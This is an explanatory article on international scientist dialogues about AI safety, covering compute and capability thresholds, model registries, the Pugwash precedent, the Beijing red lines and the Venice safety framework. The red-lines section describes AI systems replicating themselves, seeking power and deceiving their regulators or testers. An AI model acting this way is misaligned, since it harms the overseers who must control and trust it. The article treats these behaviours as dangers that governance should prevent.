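# International dialogues on AI safety and proposals for oversight of models above capability thresholds

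## What capability thresholds and expert dialogues are

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings where scientists from China, North America and Europe discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and sign joint statements on how to respond. The non-profit Safe AI Forum runs them. Since the first meeting, held in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England, the participants' central proposal has been that once an AI model passes a certain level of capability, its developer should have to register it, test it or hold it back under outside supervision. The proposal's success depends on how such a threshold operates as a rule and on what experts who hold no public office can achieve.

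### Frontier models and threshold rules

The proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that an official definition from 2023 compared models with "today's most advanced models" and that its 2024 successor dropped the word "today's", so a model can leave the category when better ones appear. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier system as one that is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. It acknowledges that this definition could miss a model trained on specialised data that is dangerous in one field but scores poorly on everything else.

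*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and puts whoever exceeds that value under more scrutiny. Thresholds are common in law outside AI. The report gives the examples of American regulators, who supervise banks with $250 billion or more in assets more strictly than smaller ones, and American consumer law, which limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million.

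A capability threshold applies that rule to what a model can do. Building one takes four steps.

1. Name a dangerous capability, for instance finding and exploiting flaws in software. This requires some account of how the ability would lead to harm: who would use it, against what, and what else they would need.
2. Measure it. Developers and outside testers give the model sets of tasks, known as evaluations, and sometimes study how much better people do at a task with the model's help.
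3. Fix the level that counts, such as giving real help with an attack on a power grid.
4. Attach a duty to that level. The developer might have to guard the model's files against theft, notify an authority, admit outside testers or pause.

A developer can still go ahead with a model above the threshold if it has put the required safeguards in place. The third step is the hardest to do in a principled way. Koessler and colleagues would start from the amount of risk that society accepts and work backwards to the capability at which a model would exceed it. When they wrote, in 2024, companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm and seldom asked how likely that was. A threshold set without considering likelihood can be too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or their targets may be well defended.

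A risk threshold sets an accepted limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. An AI version might forbid a model from raising the chance of a cyberattack costing a given sum by more than a set number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the ideal measure but too unreliable, for now, to be the sole basis for decisions. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, experts who met at the AI Action Summit in 2025 disagreed about how far the comparison with aviation and nuclear power holds. Some stressed that AI systems have little accident history and many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds.

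### Thresholds and red lines

In AI policy, "threshold" usually means a level that triggers duties when crossed, like the $250 billion mark in the example above, past which a bank stays open but answers to a stricter supervisor. A red line is a capability or behaviour that no AI system may have or show, and it works like the lead limit that keeps a toy from being sold. The IDAIS scientists drew up a list of red lines in Beijing in 2024.

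A single scheme can contain both. British nuclear regulators call a yearly risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above one in ten thousand per plant and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. In between, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. A prohibition on an AI capability also needs advance warning, because a test can find the forbidden capability only in a model that already exists. An early-warning threshold is a capability level set below a red line to show when a model may be approaching it.

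*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for international AI agreements, separates "strict" thresholds, above which an activity is forbidden, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Four of the eight proposals it covers give figures. Some of the figures are for the speed of computing hardware, but all four proposals set thresholds for the computation used to train a model. One forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations and another forbids them above 10²⁵. The other two regulate training runs above 10²⁵ and forbid them only above 10²⁷. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore be forbidden under two of the proposals and regulated under the other two.

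### Why regulators count computation

Developers have mostly written their thresholds in terms of capabilities, while regulators have used training computation as a stand-in, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. A compute threshold is a stated amount of training computation at which extra duties begin. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip or a data centre.)

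Heim and Koessler (2024) argue at length in *Training Compute Thresholds* for measuring the computation used to train a model as a proxy for its abilities. Models trained with more computation have been observed to make smaller prediction errors, and smaller errors tend to go with greater abilities. Computation is also easy to calculate, and because it costs money, a high threshold spares small firms.

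The strongest argument is probably about timing. A developer has to budget for a training run, so it knows roughly how large the run will be before it starts. Test results are available only once there is a model to test, and effects on society can be observed only after release. Bommasani and colleagues observe that it is difficult to impose a duty before anyone can tell who is subject to it. A rule that developers must register a training run in advance can therefore hardly depend on the trained model's test results.

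For the common type of language model, a short formula gives the amount. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, states it as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of training tokens (the word fragments that the model processes in training). The six is a count of arithmetic. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it.

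Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is above the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the threshold of 10²⁶ in a since-rescinded American executive order. The European Commission accepts any estimation method accurate to within 30 per cent. Here that gives a range of about 2.5 to 4.7 × 10²⁵, so an error within the permitted margin would not put the model on the other side of either threshold.

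The same total can be calculated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their top speed, and the share of that speed they actually reach. By the Commission's figures for Nvidia's widely used H100 chip (989 trillion operations per second, half of it achieved), the example model needs about 20 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for twelve weeks. A company that rents out computing power could notice a job of that size without seeing the developer's secrets. In practice, regulators have relied on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions and finds that none has an independent technical means of checking the figures.

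Newer "mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and the formula should count only those. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of such models, applies the formula this way and puts its largest model at 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the European threshold. If the 400-billion-parameter model above used 40 billion parameters per token, its total would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, also below the European threshold.

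### How good a substitute computation is

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds three camps in the literature on compute thresholds: those who want them if regulators design them well, those who would avoid them as a poor guide to risk, and those who would use them only together with other measures. The camps are closer than they sound, because the defenders propose only a limited role for thresholds. Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Capability evaluations would then determine which safeguards each model needs.

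The filter may no longer catch the right models, and the evidence for this has grown since 2024. Heim and Koessler proposed counting only the computation used in the main training run, partly because later stages of training usually added only about 1 per cent. By January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were citing this measure as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, had become more important. So had the computation a finished model uses to answer a question, which no training total includes. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four known ways to reach frontier capability while staying under a training threshold, including building on a smaller existing model and letting the finished model compute for longer.

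A fixed computation threshold also becomes outdated. Training computation for the largest models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, it grows from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ in about twenty months, and a threshold that once covered only a few models comes to cover many ordinary ones. Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. The first trend is a reason to raise the threshold and the second is a reason to lower it. Regulators can't tell which matters more from computation alone, so they also need to test what the models can do.

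### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats call negotiations between governments track one. The officials in these talks speak for their states and can commit them. In a track two dialogue, such as IDAIS, the participants are experts who do not represent their governments, and nothing they sign binds anyone. Track 1.5 dialogues are unofficial discussions in which some officials take part.

*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Rani, 2022) sets out the two main accounts of how such talks could change what states do. In the first, participants who understand their own government's worries, but are free to depart from its positions, work out a policy that officials had not considered and take it home. In the second, repeated meetings build trust and spread information, so each side becomes more confident that the other would keep an agreement. Both accounts share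 a weakness, which is that they depend on someone in power listening to the participants.

### The Pugwash precedent

IDAIS participants have invoked the Cold War, when scientists from rival blocs met to discuss nuclear weapons. The best-known of those meetings, the Pugwash Conferences, grew out of an accident. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test was far larger than its designers expected and covered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive fallout, killing one of them. The following year Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others published a manifesto calling on scientists to meet and assess the danger. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in July 1957 in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash, on the estate of a steel magnate who paid for the meeting.

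*The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how the organisers invited scientists as individuals and kept the meetings informal. A small standing committee chose the topics and participants and sent the proceedings to heads of state. National groups formed in one country after another. Pugwash also broke with its first patron, whom the American public had come to see as pro-Soviet.

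Historians credit Pugwash above all with a part in two agreements: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, and the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The talks' contribution is clearest in the 1972 case. Soviet scientists at first thought a missile shield was harmless. Their American colleagues argued that it was dangerous, because each side refrained from attacking because the other could retaliate, and a shield would take that ability away. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, recall that the Americans "worked hard to persuade them".

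There is stronger evidence that the Soviet scientists changed their own minds than that they changed their government's. Rani finds only weak evidence that they influenced the government and thinks it about equally likely that Soviet leaders would have accepted limits anyway, since they had other reasons to want them. Rani also picked the case as a probable success, so it is evidence of what track two talks can achieve at their best but a poor guide to what they typically achieve. Better evidence may be slow to arrive. Kraft and colleagues note that many of the relevant records remain secret, and Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review report*, adds that the private nature of the meetings is also an obstacle.

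Frank von Hippel, a Princeton scientist, gives a longer list of treaties as examples of scientists' influence, including the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 and the comprehensive ban of 1996. He says politicians may or may not listen, but are more likely to if the public is engaged (von Hippel (2025), in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*). Public alarm over fallout preceded Pugwash.

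Scientists were supposed to take part as individuals, but their independence varied. China's government controlled its delegation, and the Communist Party left Czechoslovak scientists no room for independence. The Americans were freer, though some kept in close touch with the White House because it made them more credible to their foreign colleagues. Rani thinks this kind of access helped make success possible. It also gave governments influence over the talks. In the early 1960s, the State Department barred scientists who advised the American arms control agency from pursuing separate contacts with Soviet colleagues through Pugwash.

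## The first dialogue in October 2023 and its call for registration

The first IDAIS meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023, according to the *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* by the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. Four computer scientists convened it. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing had both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Stuart Russell headed the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, led an AI institute at Tsinghua. The non-profit FAR.AI organised the event with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation, according to its report *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

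The scientists published their statement on 31 October, the day before the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. They said one of their aims was to inform talks between governments. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article on the dialogues in the magazine Noema, wrongly places the scientists' meeting at Bletchley Park too.

CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists nineteen signatories. Four held posts at Chinese institutions: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. Most of the others were academics in North America and Britain, including Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at Toronto who had already argued for registration. No signatory listed a post at a large American AI company, but the proposals might have covered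 the Beijing Academy, which built large models with state money.

Another signatory, Fynn Heide, later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which accepts no funding from corporate AI labs. On the day the statement came out, he and two colleagues published *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide to running such meetings that drew on Pugwash among other precedents. They recommend keeping secret who said what but consider a public summary useful. Without one, American and Chinese developers might each neglect safety because they expect the other side to neglect it. They also warn that Chinese participants will usually be closer to their government than the Americans are to theirs, which may limit what the Chinese participants can say.

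### What the signatories recommended

The signatories first warned about misuse. They wrote that people could easily get past the safety filters on existing models, and that models might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also saw a serious risk that future systems would escape human control.

Their first recommendation for national law was that anyone who creates, sells or uses a model "above a certain capability threshold" should have to register it. The rule would also apply to derivatives (modified versions made by other people) and to copies released as open source. The aim was to give governments information they lacked about emerging risks. The idea had circulated since at least July 2023, when *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) called for a simple register as the first step. *Frontier AI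 Regulation* (2023), from the same month, made registration and reporting one of three building blocks of regulation, alongside safety standards and ways to enforce them.

The signatories also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of each frontier developer's information security and model safety. Developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments and predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. The predictions are useful because they can show the authorities that a developer does not understand its own model, as when a tester gets the model to do something the developer predicted it could not do.

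The statement's demands on shutdown are much stricter. It calls for governments to define red lines and for any system that crosses one to be terminated immediately, along with all its copies. During training and again before release, developers of the most advanced models should demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross these lines. Russell said in the press release that developers who could not do this "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." The Chinese text is more explicit than the English that developers must prove this to obtain the regulator's approval. The signatories therefore wanted something close to a licence for the most advanced models, on top of registration. It is hard to see how an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, could meet the shutdown rule, because nobody can recall the copies.

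Finally, they called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. All four conveners had made a similar demand that month as co-authors of a longer paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). The paper justifies the figure by the stakes and does not calculate what the research would cost.

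The statement is about a page long, and its signatories did not specify how capable a model must be before its developer has to register it, which test would establish this, or which authority would keep the register. Lack of space does not fully explain the missing test, since Bengio and colleagues concede in their paper that if developers built highly advanced autonomous AI today, nobody would know how to test its safety properly.

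### How a model registry would work

The most detailed design came a year later, in a paper that Hadfield again co-wrote. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national database run directly by a government agency, and compares it to existing registers of drugs, medical devices and nuclear materials. European law, for example, requires companies to register any chemical they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year.

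The developer has to register a model before giving the public access to it. McKernon and colleagues considered an earlier deadline but rejected it for now, because developers try out many models that they never release, and partway through development they cannot yet report a model's abilities or its final training computation. This requirement is narrower than the Ditchley statement, which covered the creation of models as well as their sale and use. A company could train a very capable model and use it internally for months without registering it. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, through theft or loss of control during testing, and they want governments to extend oversight to development in the long run.

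To decide which models count, they give an example set of thresholds. A developer would have to register a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training computation
- at least 10¹⁴ training tokens
- at least 10¹² parameters active while the model runs
- at least 10²³ FLOP, if the training data came mainly from a high-risk field or if someone has shown that the model makes dangerous work in such a field easier

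The high-risk fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyberattacks and a model's ability to copy or improve itself. The figures are just above those for models released before 2024, so that the register would start with the next generation.

The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is below the thresholds for computation, tokens and parameters. Its developer would have to register it only if someone had shown that it could, for example, help a novice carry out a cyberattack. This requirement is the design's only capability threshold of the kind the Ditchley signatories asked for. McKernon and colleagues would have preferred to use capability throughout, but in September 2024 they judged the available tests inadequate, so they mostly used size and computation instead.

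An entry names the company responsible and describes the model's purpose, its security measures and the developer's plans for monitoring it after release. The proposal calls for less information on commercially sensitive subjects than a regulator might want.

| Subject | What the developer reports | What it can keep to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | The total, including later fine-tuning, to within 10 per cent | – |
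| Training data | The amount, to within 5 per cent, and the types, such as text or genetic data | Sources and copyright status |
| Design | The general type of model and any major innovations | Details that would let a rival copy it |
| Hardware | The combined speed of the computers and the name of any cloud provider | The location of the data centres |
| Safety tests | The methods and results of any tests it has run | – |

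The proposed register leaves out the location of data centres because a leak would help saboteurs, and government records do leak. In 2015, hackers took 22.1 million records from the American government's personnel office. Most of the register would therefore stay confidential, and the public could look up only whether a given model was on it.

The design's main weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that it would not require any particular test, so a developer that had tested nothing could register its model with no results to report. The agency would know that the model existed and how large it was, but have little idea what it could do.

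Developers would check their entries twice a year. They could group similar models into a family and file a full new entry only when a version clearly exceeded its predecessors, for instance by using 20 per cent more computation. The agency would use the entries to find the responsible company after an accident, see which models a proposed law would affect, and check compliance with any existing rules.

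Enforcement would rest mainly on customers. A business using a model large enough to require registration would have to check that it was on the register, much as a bank has to check who its clients are, and could be fined if it did not. An unregistered model would therefore lose its commercial market. Developers who failed to register would also face fines, which could be a percentage of annual turnover.

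### Registration and licensing

Under this scheme, a developer that files complete and accurate information may release its model, however dangerous the model appears from that information. A licensing authority, by contrast, decides whether a developer may proceed. In the version that Guest and colleagues outline, a developer would need a licence before *training* a highly capable model. The licence could require strong security and outside safety tests, and a model that failed the tests would not be released. The authority would also track who owned large numbers of AI chips, so that it could investigate anyone who had the means for a big training run but had not applied for a licence.

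McKernon and colleagues want a register without licensing. They argue that licensing suits mature industries, where regulators know which precautions work, and that AI safety standards had not reached that point. A register could collect evidence for later standards. This order is sensible if there is time for it. Bengio and colleagues were less sure that there was. They wanted governments to register frontier systems while developers are still building them, and also to prepare now to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable future systems.

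### The burden on open-source developers and small firms

Registration takes time and may expose trade secrets, burdens that a large company can absorb more easily than a small one. After the Bletchley summit, a critic quoted in Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2024) complained that governments had raised "very tall barriers" to entering the AI economy, and that the largest companies would gain because they already had inroads into government. People who share their models openly also argue that a rule discouraging openness could make AI less safe, because openness lets outsiders look for flaws and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology.

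Defenders of registration reply that few developers would have to register. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to spare small and predictable models and to concentrate on the few that need billion-dollar supercomputers. By the European Commission's figures for the H100 chip, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours, and any developer who can pay for that can also afford to register. There are also reasons to register open models in particular. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can cut off access, but it cannot do this for a model that others have already downloaded. McKernon and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information*, a submission to the White House, adds that developers do not need to open-source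 frontier models to spread the benefits of AI widely.

The reply is convincing for people who train their own modest models, but less so for those who adapt someone else's large one. The Ditchley signatories expressly included derivatives, and McKernon and colleagues count the original training computation together with any fine-tuning. Read literally, their rule would require a student who fine-tunes a downloaded model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and puts the result online to register it, and to set up a legal entity to do so. Their provision for families of models helps a company with many versions of its own model but does little for the student.

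One solution is to attach the duties to companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers, regardless of the particular model or its use. This would exempt the student, but presumably also a small firm that found a cheap way to develop a dangerous capability, which is the kind of case a capability threshold is meant to cover.

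### What governments agreed at Bletchley

On 1 November 2023, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of control as concerns. They also said that frontier developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. China's agreement is notable because it put the two leading AI powers behind a shared description of the danger, one close to what the scientists had published the day before.

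The declaration contains no capability threshold, register, audit requirement or shutdown rule, and it is not binding. In it, governments "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, and each country may classify risks in its own way. Robert Trager, an Oxford specialist in international relations who later joined the IDAIS meetings, said in Oxford Sparks' *Leading AI nations convene for day one of the UK AI Summit* (2023) that the countries had agreed on principles without a roadmap for cooperation. Another Oxford academic, in comments collected by the University of Oxford (2023), thought the focus on future models had become an excuse and asked why governments were so reluctant to regulate the harms that AI was already causing. The closest measure to compulsory registration that week was an American executive order of 30 October, which required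 developers to report very large training runs.

The summit's second day produced a more practical plan, which did not include China. In the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, backed government-led tests of new models before and after release. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to carry out such tests. The plan was voluntary and gave no government the power to stop a release.

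The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records a suggestion that a model reaching certain capability thresholds might be presumed dangerous until its developer proved it safe, which would create "gates" that it had to pass before release. The summary does not say who suggested this, so it is weak evidence that the Ditchley statement had reached the negotiators. Participants put the idea on a list of "more ambitious policies" for later summits in South Korea and France, but they did commission a scientific report on the risks of frontier AI, and the British government chose Bengio to lead it.

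For the time being, thresholds were left to the companies. Five days before the summit, the British government had published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of safety practices. Under one of them, a developer sets its own risk thresholds in advance, tells the government when a model reaches one, and prepares to pause if the promised safeguards are not ready. The government said it was not "suggesting or mandating" any particular combination of these practices.

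## The 2024 dialogues on red lines and tiered safety requirements

The scientists at Ditchley Park had asked governments to define red lines but had not proposed any themselves. The Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI hosted the second dialogue in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, where the participants wrote a list of red lines. Six months later, participants in the third dialogue, in Venice, worked out how a government might learn that a model was approaching one.

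### The five red lines

Twenty-four people signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The newcomers included Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had left Google the year before to warn about AI, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance also signed. Both companies are large Chinese developers. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the organisation Concordia AI, neither signatory had previously expressed much concern about frontier risks. The newsletter adds that the statement is not binding and did not commit the two companies to anything concrete.

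The signatories called their list "non-exhaustive". It has five entries:

1. Autonomous replication or improvement. No AI system should be able to make copies of itself or raise its own abilities unless humans have explicitly approved this and are helping. The ban extends to building new systems as capable as itself or more so.
2. Power seeking. No AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
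3. Assisting weapon development. No AI system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. Cyberattacks. No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. Deception. No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines.

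These red lines forbid different kinds of things, which affects how models have to be tested. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid abilities, so a model crosses them once it is able to do these things, even if it never has. The line on power seeking forbids conduct, but the word "unduly" leaves the threshold undefined. The weapons line mainly forbids a model from increasing people's abilities, so testers have to compare what people can do with and without it. Enforcing the other four lines depends on the deception line, because regulators use tests to check for violations, and a model that could fool its testers would make the results unreliable.

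### Registration, market access and the meeting with officials

The Beijing signatories wanted governments to immediately start registering models and training runs above set levels of computation or capability. The Ditchley statement had mentioned only models above a capability threshold. Adding a computation threshold lets a regulator require registration before training starts. The signatories also wanted the register to give governments both information and "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", which goes well beyond the registry that McKernon and colleagues designed later that year.

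The plan would use trade to enforce the requirements. National regulators would all adopt them, an international audit would check each country's rules, and access to global markets would depend on passing the audit. The signatories thought this would effectively prevent anyone from building a system that breaches a red line. That seems optimistic, because losing foreign customers is a heavy penalty for a company that sells abroad but hardly matters to an army or to a developer that keeps its best model for its own use. The plan would also require the United States and China to let outsiders judge their laws.

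The signatories repeated the Ditchley demand that developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. HongJiang Zhang signed both statements, but when speaking for himself that month he called for "at least 10 or 15%", according to AI Safety in China. A joint statement is therefore weak evidence of what a signatory would argue for at home.

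On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the developer 01.AI. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify 'red lines' on AI risks* took their presence as a sign of tacit official endorsement. Neither report is strong evidence of a change in policy. FAR.AI was one of the organisers and named no official, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything. There is better evidence of agreement among the experts. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who took part, called the agreement "remarkable" in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024).

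### The three Venice proposals

The third dialogue took place in Venice on 5–8 September 2024, in a building of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. The Venice signatories include Sam Bowman of Anthropic, the first from a large American AI company, according to the lists on the organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Policymakers, including the former Irish president Mary Robinson, joined on the second day. The participants made three proposals in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024).

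They first proposed emergency preparedness agreements. Each state would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. The states would agree on a minimum set of measures: registering models, disclosing information about them, reporting incidents, and setting tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger a planned response. Gillian Hadfield explained the need for emergency preparedness by asking "who are you going to call?" if models began to improve themselves six months later. She was quoted in a New York Times article that Portside republished as *A.I. Pioneers Call for Protections Against 'Catastrophic Risks'*.

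Their second proposal was a Safety Assurance Framework, which sets out what a developer has to show at each level of capability. The third was independent research on ways for states to verify the safety claims of developers and, eventually, of other states. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for this research through global funds. The archived statement says these funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, while the version Noema printed gives a target of a third.

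Futurism complained that the signatories were clear about what to do but relatively vague about the risks and how they might arise. The criticism is fair if the Venice text is read alone, since the participants relied on the Beijing list for their examples. In FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the conveners, claimed that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements in writing policies and regulations, but he did not name any regulation.

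### How the Safety Assurance Framework works

The Venice participants based the framework on early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels set below the red lines. A developer's safety obligations depend on how its model's capabilities compare with these thresholds.

| Where the model stands | What the developer does | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Below the early-warning threshold | Limited but regular testing for worrying capabilities | Independent auditors, before release |
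| Above the early-warning threshold | Submits a high-confidence safety case | Independent experts, whose approval a state could require before further training or release |
| Over a red line | Neither develops nor releases the model | National authority |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and carmakers and hospitals have since adopted it. The Venice signatories asked for one because they thought tests give only a "coarse-grained" picture of a model. They defined it as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. In Noema's version, the developer has to show "a low probability of harm". Noema's wording is easier to apply, because a regulator can put a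 number on a probability but would have to guess what the scientific community will accept.

After release, developers and authorities would have to monitor the model's behaviour, keep databases of incidents and report when someone builds AI into a critical system. Software would also check that the assumptions in the safety case still hold, and shut the model down if someone runs it under other conditions.

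For example, a regulator could apply the red line on cyberattacks to a hypothetical model called Heron. The signatories gave no figures, so the regulator might count losses above $10 million as serious. Heron would cross the regulator's early-warning threshold if it broke into a practice copy of a small company's network, without human help, in more than 10% of attempts.

1. The developer registers the training run in advance, because the planned computation is above the level for registration.
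2. Halfway through training, Heron fails all 50 attempts on the practice network. The developer records the result and carries on.
3. Near the end of training it succeeds in 9 attempts out of 50, or 18 per cent. The regulator requires approval at this point, so training stops while independent experts read a safety case.
4. The developer argues that Heron still cannot get into a well-defended network such as a bank's, that filters block requests for attacks, and that the model will run only on the developer's own servers with no open internet connection. The experts approve it for that use.
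5. A year later a customer connects Heron to a tool that opens the internet to it. An automatic check detects the connection and shuts that copy down.
6. The developer's next model takes $20 million from a simulated bank during testing. It is over the red line, and the developer may not release it.

In the example, the forbidden model exists by the last step, and a thief could copy it. The early-warning threshold prevents this only if the gap between it and the red line is larger than the progress a model makes between tests. If Heron's successor had gone from failing on the small network to robbing the bank between two tests, there would have been no warning.

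The other difficulty is the meaning of "system". Suppose Heron could rob the bank without its filters but not with them. If the filters count as part of the system, the developer would be allowed to offer Heron as a closed service but not to release its weights, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the filters. The Beijing signatories did not say whether a system includes its filters.

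### The dispute over the burden of proof

The Beijing signatories put "the onus" on developers to show convincingly, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross a red line. This burden of proof would keep a model that nobody understands in the laboratory, whereas the developer could sell it if a regulator had to show that it was dangerous.

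Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, defend this by pointing to other dangerous industries. The designer of a nuclear reactor, for example, has to show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. In their scheme for AI, the regulator sets the limits and the developer shows that it stays below them. Their example limits include a 1 in 100,000 chance that AI-enabled biological weapons lead to a major threat to global security, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unprecedented concentration of power. They offer these figures as illustrations and don't attach a time period. A real limit would need one, because 1 in 100,000 per year is much looser than 1 in 100,000 over the life of the industry.

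Wasil and colleagues also argue that a poorly understood system is risky for that reason alone. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen unexpected erosion on earlier flights, and the safe landing of those flights did not guarantee that the next would be safe. The same reasoning applies well to AI, because developers cannot fully explain why their models behave as they do, so a clean record so far proves little. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise has states set the limits and developers make the case for safety. It suggests that the duty to make this case could encourage companies to release models in phases.

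*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, who split over whether red lines would work for AI that carries out AI research by itself. One said that "the more concrete your red line", the more "decoupled" it becomes from the danger. For example, a limit on a test score is easy to enforce, but a model can exceed it harmlessly or do damage while staying below it. Others feared that a line set too early would block useful work and that one set too late would be useless. Five preferred mandatory reporting and similar transparency rules, which would in effect keep the register but drop the prohibitions. One former employee of a frontier developer called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The sample was not random, and the interviewers asked about only one of the five Beijing red lines.

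Existing law offers negotiators little to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that where these jurisdictions prohibit anything about general-purpose AI, they mostly prohibit particular uses. The state has to enforce those bans by catching violators, whereas a ban on a capability requires the developer to comply before the model reaches the market. Negotiators would find the fewest national precedents for the gravest harms.

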